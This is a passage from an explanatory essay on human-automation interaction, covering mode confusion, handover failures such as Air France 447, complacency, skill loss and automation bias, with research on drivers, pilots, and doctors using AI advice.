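The method is easy to try on an invented controller for the chemical plant's cooling valve. The operator has an AUTO button, a MANUAL button, a lever for moving the valve by hand, and one lamp.

| Machine state | What the controller does | Lamp | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
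| Manual | Leaves the valve to the operator | Off | AUTO button leads to Regulating |
| Regulating | Holds the temperature | On | MANUAL button leads to Manual; moving the lever leads to Paused; a temperature near the limit leads to Guarding |
| Paused | Leaves the valve where the lever put it | On | AUTO button leads to Regulating; MANUAL button leads to Manual |
| Guarding | Holds the temperature and ignores the lever and the MANUAL button | On | A fall in temperature leads to Regulating |

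The operator's manual is shorter and describes two modes. When the lamp is off, the operator controls the valve, and AUTO turns the lamp on. When the lamp is on, the controller holds the temperature and corrects any movement of the lever. MANUAL turns the lamp off.

Four pairs can occur. Both models agree when the machine is in Manual with the lamp off and when it is in Regulating with the lamp on.

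The operator moves the lever. The machine goes to Paused, but the lamp stays on. She believes the controller is holding the temperature, but it isn't, so this is an error state. It is also a blocking state, because pressing AUTO would restart regulation, but her manual contains no reason to press it when the lamp is already on.

In Guarding, the operator correctly believes that the controller is holding the temperature but wrongly expects MANUAL to give her control of the valve, so this is an augmenting state.

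Three signs are enough for the console's four modes. Manual and Paused can share the dark lamp because in both modes the operator controls the valve, AUTO starts regulation, and MANUAL leaves her in charge. The instruction manual then needs one more line saying that moving the lever turns the lamp off. Guarding needs its own sign. An engineer told only to "improve mode awareness" might well have added an unnecessary fourth sign.

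The Asiana 214 crash involved two of the same faults. A crew that believes the autothrottle is controlling speed while it is in HOLD is in an error state. The crew is also in a blocking state, because turning off both flight directors would restore speed control, but the manuals didn't mention this. Both faults came from gaps in the user model that Boeing and Asiana had given the pilots, not from the display, which distinguished HOLD from the other modes.

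The method has limits even for a simple machine. It assumes that the operator reads every sign, so it would pass a display that nobody looks at. It also takes the user model from the manual, which can be quite different from what users believe.

### What drivers believe

Drivers get far less training than pilots, and their beliefs vary a lot. For *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (2024), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues surveyed 838 people, most of them in the United States and Britain. They asked who would control speed, distance and steering after the driver touched a pedal or the wheel while the car was driving itself, and compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands.

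In partly automated cars, which the driver has to supervise, 46% of respondents thought they would control the speed after turning the steering wheel, but in all nine brands the car keeps controlling it. After pressing the accelerator, 86% expected to control the speed, although about half of the brands leave the car's speed control on. Respondents were split, yet hardly anyone chose "I don't know", so they were not obviously aware of being unsure.

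About 85% of drivers expected to control the distance to the car ahead after pressing the brake pedal, which is correct for all nine brands. Most of the others presumably thought the car would still do it. This error was less common than the one about steering, but I expect it to be more dangerous, because drivers who wrongly think the car is handling a task won't do it themselves, whereas those who wrongly think the task is theirs usually will.

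Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg. The test car, a Volvo, offered manual driving, a supervised Level 2 mode, and a Level 3 mode in which drivers could let go of the wheel and look away until the car prompted them to take over. The researchers simulated Level 3 with a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a person hidden in the back seat did the driving. Before the 45-minute drive, the drivers got about as much explanation as a dealer gives someone buying a new car.

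| What happened | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 15, or 4 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know the mode after a request to take over | 3 | 3 |

The second row has two figures because the paper's table and text disagree, so only the number of attempts is usable. In the last row, two of the three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it went to manual.

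*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) analysed the same 16 drivers, each of whom used two interfaces, one of them a redesign meant to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. It found errors with both and attributed them largely to what drivers already believed about automated cars. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that this redesign did not eliminate the errors. The redesign may have made one part of the problem worse. Drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 seven times with the new interface and four times with the old one. The old interface showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel, while the new one had a small icon. These events involved only five drivers, so the difference could easily be chance.

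Some people don't know that a mode exists. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping.

### Can behaviour show what a driver believes?

Most of the highway figures count what drivers did, and researchers disagree about how much such counts reveal. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver in a supervised mode who picks up his phone and answers a text from his spouse. He may think the car is driving itself, or he may know he should be watching the road and have decided that the text matters more. An observer sees the same behaviour either way. A driver with the wrong mode in mind may also do the right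 thing by luck, or because the interface prompted him to.

Kim and colleagues suggest several reasons why drivers let go of the wheel 11 times in Level 2. The drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, been testing the car, mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, or carried over a habit from Level 3. In two cases the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like testing. Kim and colleagues still count all 11 as mode confusion because they deliberately widen the term to include drivers who know the mode but don't behave accordingly.

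The wide definition is defensible for a regulator who only wants to know how often people let go of the wheel when they shouldn't. It is less useful for choosing remedies, because a clearer mode display will not stop a driver who has read the display and is texting anyway. The three drivers who said they did not know what mode they were in are better evidence of mode confusion in the strict sense than the larger counts.

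Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) describe the weaknesses of other measures in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report for the Dutch road authority. Questionnaires are cheap but subjective. A slow reaction may come from fatigue. Stopping a simulation to question the driver interrupts the task under study. The researchers conclude that no single method is enough, and Plum and Shi also favour combining methods. Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) proposed one such combination, which uses a questionnaire to test what drivers know and compares the answers with where they look and how they drive. This takes longer, which may be why small studies rarely do it.

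### Modes without names

The autothrottle, the cooling controller and the Volvo each have a written list of modes, but a learned system may not have one.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires the driver to supervise it, despite its name. In its release notes for version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. The driver sees a feature that is either on or off. While it is on, the network could yield readily at one type of junction and push ahead at another, without any engineer having chosen or named the boundary between these behaviors.

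Two system behaviours can reasonably be treated as separate modes if the same action or inaction by the driver is safe under one and unsafe under the other, regardless of what the engineers call them. Variations that don't make this difference need not count as separate modes.

An update can move these boundaries without any indication on the display. A driver who has learned where the car hesitates may find the next day that it hesitates somewhere else.

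Some systems also switch between models without the user asking. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the rule for changing modes could change too.

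GPT-5 users could often tell from the wait that the slower model was answering, but they could not see the rule that had selected it. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router that chose between models had been down for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable as a result. Users had noticed worse answers under the same name, a clear case of automation surprise. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering, and within days OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking settings, which gave names to modes that already existed.

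An AI adviser in a control room could have the same arrangement, with the supplier sending routine alarms to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better one. A difficult alarm that looked routine would then go to the cheap model, and the operator would trust its diagnosis as much as she had learned to trust the better model's.

### Why the comparison fails, and what might replace it

Degani and Heymann's method needs a machine model with a finite list of states. OpenAI could at least have listed the models the GPT-5 router chose between, though not the exact conditions for reaching each one. No such list exists for a neural network that drives a car. The network's code and weights describe its behaviour completely, but as an enormous calculation on camera images, not as states that an analyst could pair with a driver's beliefs.

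Engineers can still check the modes and interface around a learned component. If a neural network replaces the formula inside the cooling controller's Regulating state, the four states, the buttons and the lamp stay the same, and so does the analysis. But the network could classify an unusual combination of high temperature and low flow as a sensor fault and keep the valve shut. The analysis would still find nothing wrong with Regulating, because the machine model includes the assumption that the controller holds the temperature in that state, which is false for that combination.

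There are several partial substitutes, and user tests support some of them better than others.

A confidence display shows how sure the system is, so that the operator can be more careful when confidence drops. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested such a display with drivers in a simulator in 2013. Drivers who had it took control faster when they needed to and trusted the car less, though they also spent more time looking away from the road. This suggests that people can use such a signal, but it doesn't show that a learned system can produce a good one. A network may be confident even when it is wrong about an unfamiliar situation.

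An operating-domain monitor checks whether conditions are within the limits that the engineers tested, and withdraws the automation if they aren't. Harel's proposed safe mode falls into this category. The simulated Level 3 mode in Gothenburg had a simple domain, defined by road type, speed, traffic and lane markings, and was available to the driver only when those conditions were met. Drivers still tried 19 times to start it elsewhere. In a real car, a monitor would block these attempts, so they would be harmless as long as the driver noticed that the mode hadn't started. A boundary inside the tested domain is a harder problem, because crossing it wouldn't trigger the monitor.

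Release notes could tell operators what has changed. Tesla's notes for version 12 explained how the company had built the new software, which is of little use to a driver who wants to know at which junctions it behaves differently. Tesla may not have known which junctions were affected. Owners also might not read better notes, since many in Mohammad and colleagues' survey did not know about equipment that came with their car. The owners who were both correct and confident about their equipment tended to have used it already, to have had clear feedback from the car, or to have had an explanation from the dealer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a short guided drive after a major update might work better than a page of text. Mohammad and colleagues recommend testing guided first use, but nobody has yet shown that it helps with a change in a learned system.

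The most ambitious substitute is to recover the missing list of states from the system's behaviour. Engineers would run the system through many simulated situations, group those in which it behaves alike, and use the groups as states in an approximate machine model. They could then apply Degani and Heymann's comparison to that model. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did something similar in 2018, extracting simple state machines from small recurrent neural networks. A driving network is vastly larger, and the extracted model would cover only the situations the engineers had thought to simulate. They would also have to repeat the work after every update. Even then, somebody would need to find out whether drivers can learn and remember a list of states that no designer intended, since many cannot say whether they or the car controls the speed after they turn the wheel.

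## What goes wrong when automation hands control to a person?

An operator who knows which mode the automation is in can still perform poorly when it stops and she has to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An outdated understanding of the process and faded manual skill, both described by Bainbridge, are its main causes.

### The stages of a handover

Suppose an AI stops controlling the cooling valve at a chemical plant. The operator can fail at any stage from then until the temperature is steady.

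| Stage | What should happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request or silent failure | The AI asks her to take the valve | The request comes too late, or the AI fails without one |
| Noticing | She realises that the valve is now hers | She is looking elsewhere, or other alarms drown out the request |
| Rebuilding the process model | She finds out the temperature, the flow and what the AI was doing | She learns that the AI has stopped but not why |
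| Choosing | She picks a response that fits the fault | She picks one that fits a more familiar fault |
| Acting | She moves the valve | She moves it too far, or the wrong way |
| Stabilising | She keeps correcting until the temperature settles | She goes back to diagnosing the fault too early |

The stages overlap in practice, and people in a hurry often act before they understand.

In an announced handover, the automation asks the operator to take over, and the timing of the request limits how long she has to respond. In an unannounced handover, the automation stops or makes a mistake without any signal, so she has to detect the problem herself. An operator can also take over because she dislikes what the machine is doing. She then chooses the moment and usually has some idea of the situation, but she may not know everything she has switched off, which can lead to mode errors.

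These categories are less clean than they look, because an alarm can tell a crew that the automation has quit without telling them why.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published the official account in its 2012 final report.

The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier to rest, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control then switched themselves off. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds and the engines worked throughout, but the plane crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

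The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. A loud warning sounded, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". But the change in the speed display was much less conspicuous.

The crew struggled to rebuild their process model. About ten seconds later, both pilots called out that they had lost their speeds. The computers had already rejected the speed measurements, but the crew received no message about this. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the messages replaced one another quickly while the second pilot tried to read them out. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

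Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator some months before, in a scenario without any of these messages. The BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had never applied the procedure's emergency manoeuvre either.

The pilot flying moved the stick far from side to side to keep the wings level, and pulled the nose up sharply. The BEA calls these inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributes them to surprise and a lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude. The aircraft was also responding differently from usual because its flight control software had switched to a backup set of rules.

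The second pilot saw the climb and told his colleague to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, and the second pilot returned to the failure messages. He then changed the source of the data on his colleague's display, which unintentionally prolonged the wrong speed reading there. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying mostly kept it up.

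The stall warning then became misleading because the feedback in this control loop had reversed. Its software treated the angle measurements as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he apparently responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

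### Why pulling up could make sense

The BEA lists the pilots' inappropriate control inputs among the events that led to the crash. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was a nose-up command while the aircraft was stalling. France and Thomas used this accident to demonstrate an extension of STPA, which adds three questions about why the command might have seemed right to the pilots. The investigators' findings suggest answers to each.

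The pilot may have raised the nose to hold his cruising level, or because he remembered a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2011) describes the traditional stall training as applying full power and lowering the nose as little as possible. That can work near the ground, but the engines have much less spare power at cruising altitude.

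He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. In normal operation the software prevents stalls, but the backup rules had removed that protection. He may have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of excessive speed, since a minute later he said he had the impression that they "have speed".

The instruments may have supported these beliefs. Two short stall warnings at the start could have seemed false. The flight director disappeared from the display, then came back with a nose-up command, in a mode neither pilot called out.

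These are hypotheses, because the pilot never said what he was trying to do. They are more useful than "pilot error" because each suggests a different fix. Investigators recommended studying whether cockpits should show the wing's angle to the air and questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically, two design issues that more stall training alone would not have addressed.

The extension adds less here than the example might suggest, because the BEA reached most of these explanations without STPA. France and Thomas also worked on an accident whose outcome everyone knew, so their analysis cannot show that engineers would have found the same scenarios in advance. According to *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017), Airbus's designers had apparently not imagined a crew that could not recognise a prolonged stall. A method that makes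 analysts ask how a pilot might come to pull up in a stall would at least have raised the question.

The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had known about the icing. They worked on better probes and considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed, but nobody took into account that some crews had not used it.

### How much time drivers need

Drivers usually have much less time to take over than a crew at cruising altitude. Researchers call the time between a takeover request and the hazard the time budget. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 210 metres in a seven-second budget. If the driver has to stop and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres. That leaves 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds, to look up, understand the situation and start braking.

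In a 2013 driving simulator experiment with 32 participants, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over from the automation. Drivers with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took longer.

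That average hides the slow drivers, so seven seconds may be less generous than it looks. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and take back control when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the car travelled about 800 metres during the slowest handover. Drivers who know that nothing is urgent may take their time, so the range is better evidence about planned handovers than about emergencies.

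Studies usually measure takeover time only until the driver first moves the wheel or pedals or switches off the automation. In a 2018 simulator study by Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues, 90% of distracted drivers had switched it off after seven or eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at the mirror and the speed display. These drivers were acting before they had rebuilt their process model. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A system that gives seven seconds' warning may get a prompt response from a driver who does not yet know what is in the next lane.

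Simulators also leave out fear and injury, and participants generally expect something to happen. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, adds that researchers have concentrated too much on the moment of the takeover request. Kim's review of earlier studies found that the information drivers get from the interface while the car is driving also affects how they perform.

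### Complacency and vigilance

In partly automated cars, taking over is harder when the car does not ask the driver to, because the driver must already be watching. Staying watchful is difficult for two reasons.

Vigilance decline is a loss of attention over a single period of watching, and a break helps. The laboratory studies that Bainbridge cited showed this effect. Complacency is checking too little because one assumes the system is working. It builds up with good experience of the system, and even a rested operator can be complacent.

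Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated complacency in 1993 by having volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand, manage its fuel and monitor an automated engine display. The volunteers detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it varied. Volunteers who only monitored the display did not show the effect, so complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to attend to. It is partly reasonable, because checking a machine that is nearly always right takes attention away from those tasks.

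Drivers have plenty of other things to do in a car, and the effect of longer use of driver assistance is mixed. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reviews studies in which drivers with adaptive cruise control paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly, as well as one that found no change in speed or following distance. In another study, drivers who had used lane keeping still looked away from the road for longer after returning to manual driving, so the habit may persist when the automation is off.

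Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency* summarises a recent experiment with supervised driving automation in which trust rose with exposure, regardless of what drivers had learned beforehand. Those whose trust rose most also reported more mind-wandering. Drivers who had learned how the system worked reacted faster when they suddenly had to take over, while those who had learned its limits did no better than the rest. This is a problem for manufacturers who rely on lists of warnings. But the link between trust and mind-wandering is a correlation, and trust doesn't always rise with exposure. In a road test of a prototype Level 3 car that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite, drivers understood the system better with practice, but their overall trust did not rise.

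These hazards do not mean that automation makes transport more dangerous on balance. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that accident rates continued to fall after airlines introduced more automated aircraft in the 1980s. It says automation relocated human error rather than eliminating it.

### What driver monitoring can detect

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by measuring force on the steering wheel or tracking their eyes and head with a camera. A driver can pass the force check by resting a hand on the wheel while reading. A camera can detect the reading, but not whether a driver who is looking ahead has understood that the car will not brake. In the experiment on trust, drivers whose eyes kept returning to the centre of the road reported less mind-wandering, so patterns of gaze may reveal more than where a driver is looking at one moment. Nobody has shown that a production car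 can use these patterns to prevent crashes.

In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed the first investigation, it immediately opened another into whether the recall had been enough, because updated cars were still crashing.

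Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving and watches the driver with a camera. NHTSA began investigating it after two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles at night, and stepped up the investigation in January 2025. The agency noted that the system's cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid false braking. For the driver, this deliberate limit is a silent failure. In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports of the cars running red lights and entering the wrong lanes. A driver supervising such a car has to recognise within a second or two that it isn't going to stop.

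These investigations show that a driver can have several seconds and a clear view and still not intervene. However, they look for defects and don't estimate how common inattention is, and crash counts mean little without the distance driven.

### Skill loss

More time would not help an operator who has forgotten how to do the job, or who never learned it. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude. An internal Air France safety review found that some long-haul pilots and some pilots trained from scratch had poor piloting abilities. Because pilots almost never fly by hand at high altitude, it is hard to tell whether the co-pilots had lost the skill or never learned it.

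Drivers notice something similar. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had assistance features, and several said that parking had become harder without sensors or a rear-view camera. One man said his wife struggled to reverse a loan car that had no camera. These are impressions, and the study did not test anyone's parking.

There is stronger quantitative evidence from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after.

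| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

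The study was observational, so the AI may not be the cause. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection. Yet doctors using it here found adenomas in fewer patients than they had unaided a few months earlier (last row of the table), so something else may also have changed.

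Even if the AI did cause the fall, "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it. Three months is a short time for a veteran to lose an ability. Doctors used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may have searched less actively without it, and might recover within days. The study did not follow them long enough to tell, though a missed adenoma is equally dangerous to the patient either way. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, test them all without it, and test them again after a period of unaided work.

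### Which remedies help

The comparison of five and seven seconds supports asking drivers to take over earlier, but this works only if the system can predict that it will reach its limits, as a car can when it approaches the end of a mapped motorway. An earlier request would not have helped the drivers in the Tesla crashes, because their cars had not detected a need to hand over control.

Designers can also transfer control in steps, for example by letting the car hold its lane while the driver takes over the speed. The driver then has less to do at once but must know which tasks the car is still handling, and many drivers already get that wrong. The crew of Air France 447 faced a similar problem. The aircraft's backup rules kept some automatic protections and dropped others, but the message shown to the crew indicated only that protections were lost. Clear displays might solve this, but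 the evidence for gradual transfer comes mostly from simulators.

Where stopping is safe, the most dependable remedy is for the system to stop itself. Under the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, a car that asks the driver to take over must in most cases allow at least ten seconds, then stop if the driver does not respond. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time. Automatic shutdown serves the same purpose in a chemical plant. However, a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Automatic stopping also depends on the system recognising that it needs to stop.

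In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An operator who moves a valve by hand for ten minutes each shift may therefore be practising the skill that is less likely to fade, and should also practise diagnosing faults with the AI switched off.

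Drills work better when people do not know what is coming. In an earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well when these came as they had in training, but much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots, one with unpredictable and varied scenarios, and that group did better in a later surprise test. Both samples were small, and the tests took place in simulators. They also came soon after training, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

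The BEA doubted that simulators could reproduce every way airspeed readings fail. Varied drills may still teach a crew to steady the aircraft before they look for the cause. A useful drill for the plant operator would have the AI give a confident but wrong diagnosis during a routine simulator session, and no one would tell her beforehand that the exercise was about the AI.

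## When do people accept wrong advice from an AI?

An operator who has kept her skills and has plenty of time can still accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI because the system is usually right. This is called automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety review, distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert. For example, the operator never looks at the cooling flow because the AI hasn't mentioned it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong guidance despite contradictory evidence. For example, the operator accepts the AI's diagnosis of a faulty sensor although the flow reading points to a stuck valve.

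Accepting a wrong diagnosis and missing a problem the AI didn't report may need different remedies. An operator can compare a diagnosis on the screen with the instruments, but when the AI reports nothing, she has no prompt to check them.

### Counting the errors

An operator who gives a wrong answer after seeing an AI's advice might have made the same mistake without it, so researchers often ask people for an answer both before and after showing them the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and then judged again.

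In a right-to-wrong switch, a person gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and in a wrong-to-right switch, they replace a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. Both counts depend on how often the AI is wrong, so researchers also calculate how often people take correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and how often they resist wrong advice when their first answer was right. Someone who does well on both measures shows appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A related aim, trust calibration, is to match a person's trust to how reliable the AI is. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace the counts, because it measures a belief and reliance is behaviour.

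A made-up example shows why average accuracy is not enough. An operator diagnoses 1,000 alarms, deciding for each whether the fault is in the process or in a sensor. She would get 700 right alone, and the AI gets 800 right. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer half the time.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Alarms | She switches | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 0 | 560 |
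| Right | Wrong | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 190 | 750 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but 70 of her 250 errors are ones she would not have made alone. On the 200 alarms where the AI is wrong, her accuracy falls from 70% to 35%. If those alarms include most of the stuck valves, the plant could be less safe even though her average accuracy has improved.

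If a person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and she switches to the AI's answer in a fraction *f* of disagreements regardless of who is right, her final accuracy is *p* + *f*(*a* − *p*). In the example, this is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad gains only if the AI is more accurate than she is, and she would then do best to follow it every time. She can be more accurate than both the AI and her own unaided judgment only if she switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

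How often people agree with an AI is a poor guide to when they accept its wrong advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely between the studies.

### From cockpits to clinics

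Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on this question in the 1990s. In one of their experiments, people who flew a simulated aircraft with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They also followed the aid's recommendations when valid instruments contradicted it. Professional pilots behaved similarly in a 1998 cockpit study. According to Stein, pilots who had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut one down in the simulator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* adds that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

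A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found automation bias across many fields, even when users knew the system was imperfect. Stein reports that clinicians in controlled studies of decision support changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The operator in the table does so in 7% of cases.

In a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of hospital patients. Advice from an accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects combined in proportion to how often each kind of advice appeared, the benefit would disappear once about one recommendation in five came from the biased AI.

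### Physicians with ChatGPT

Large language models give fluent advice on almost any case, and their users may have had some training in the models' weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and a team in Pakistan tested whether such training protects doctors from accepting wrong advice, and reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

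In one trial, physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw unaltered recommendations, and half saw recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but possible for a trained doctor to identify. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share who put the correct diagnosis first was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

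The harm in an affected case was probably larger than these averages. Only half of the cases had errors, so if those cases accounted for the whole loss, the gap in them would be about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research for doctors.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the other group, rather than from doctors giving up right answers for wrong ones. The trial shows that flawed advice is much worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. The error rate was also far higher than one would expect from a useful product. With rarer errors, the average loss would be smaller, but doctors might also check the advice less.

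### Mammogram readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, both with and without AI. They first interpreted 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked healthy tissue in another 14.

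For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% to 39% when they used the AI. A typical reader caught five or six of the 14 instead of ten. This is a clear omission error by specialists who had found most of these cancers unaided.

Readers did better with the AI on healthy cases that it wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on their own but only two did with the AI. The AI's highest score for any area in that case was 35 out of 100, and the readers may have found such a low score reassuring.

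In a study in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

The British study was a small pilot with one company's software. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI. They always read the cases without AI first, but practice or memory should have improved their second reading, so the order is unlikely to explain the fall. Because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, the study is useful for showing how AI errors affect readers but not for estimating whether AI helps screening overall.

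Other studies suggest that it can. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. These results are compatible because concentrating on marked areas is efficient when the marks are right but dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else.

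### Car prices

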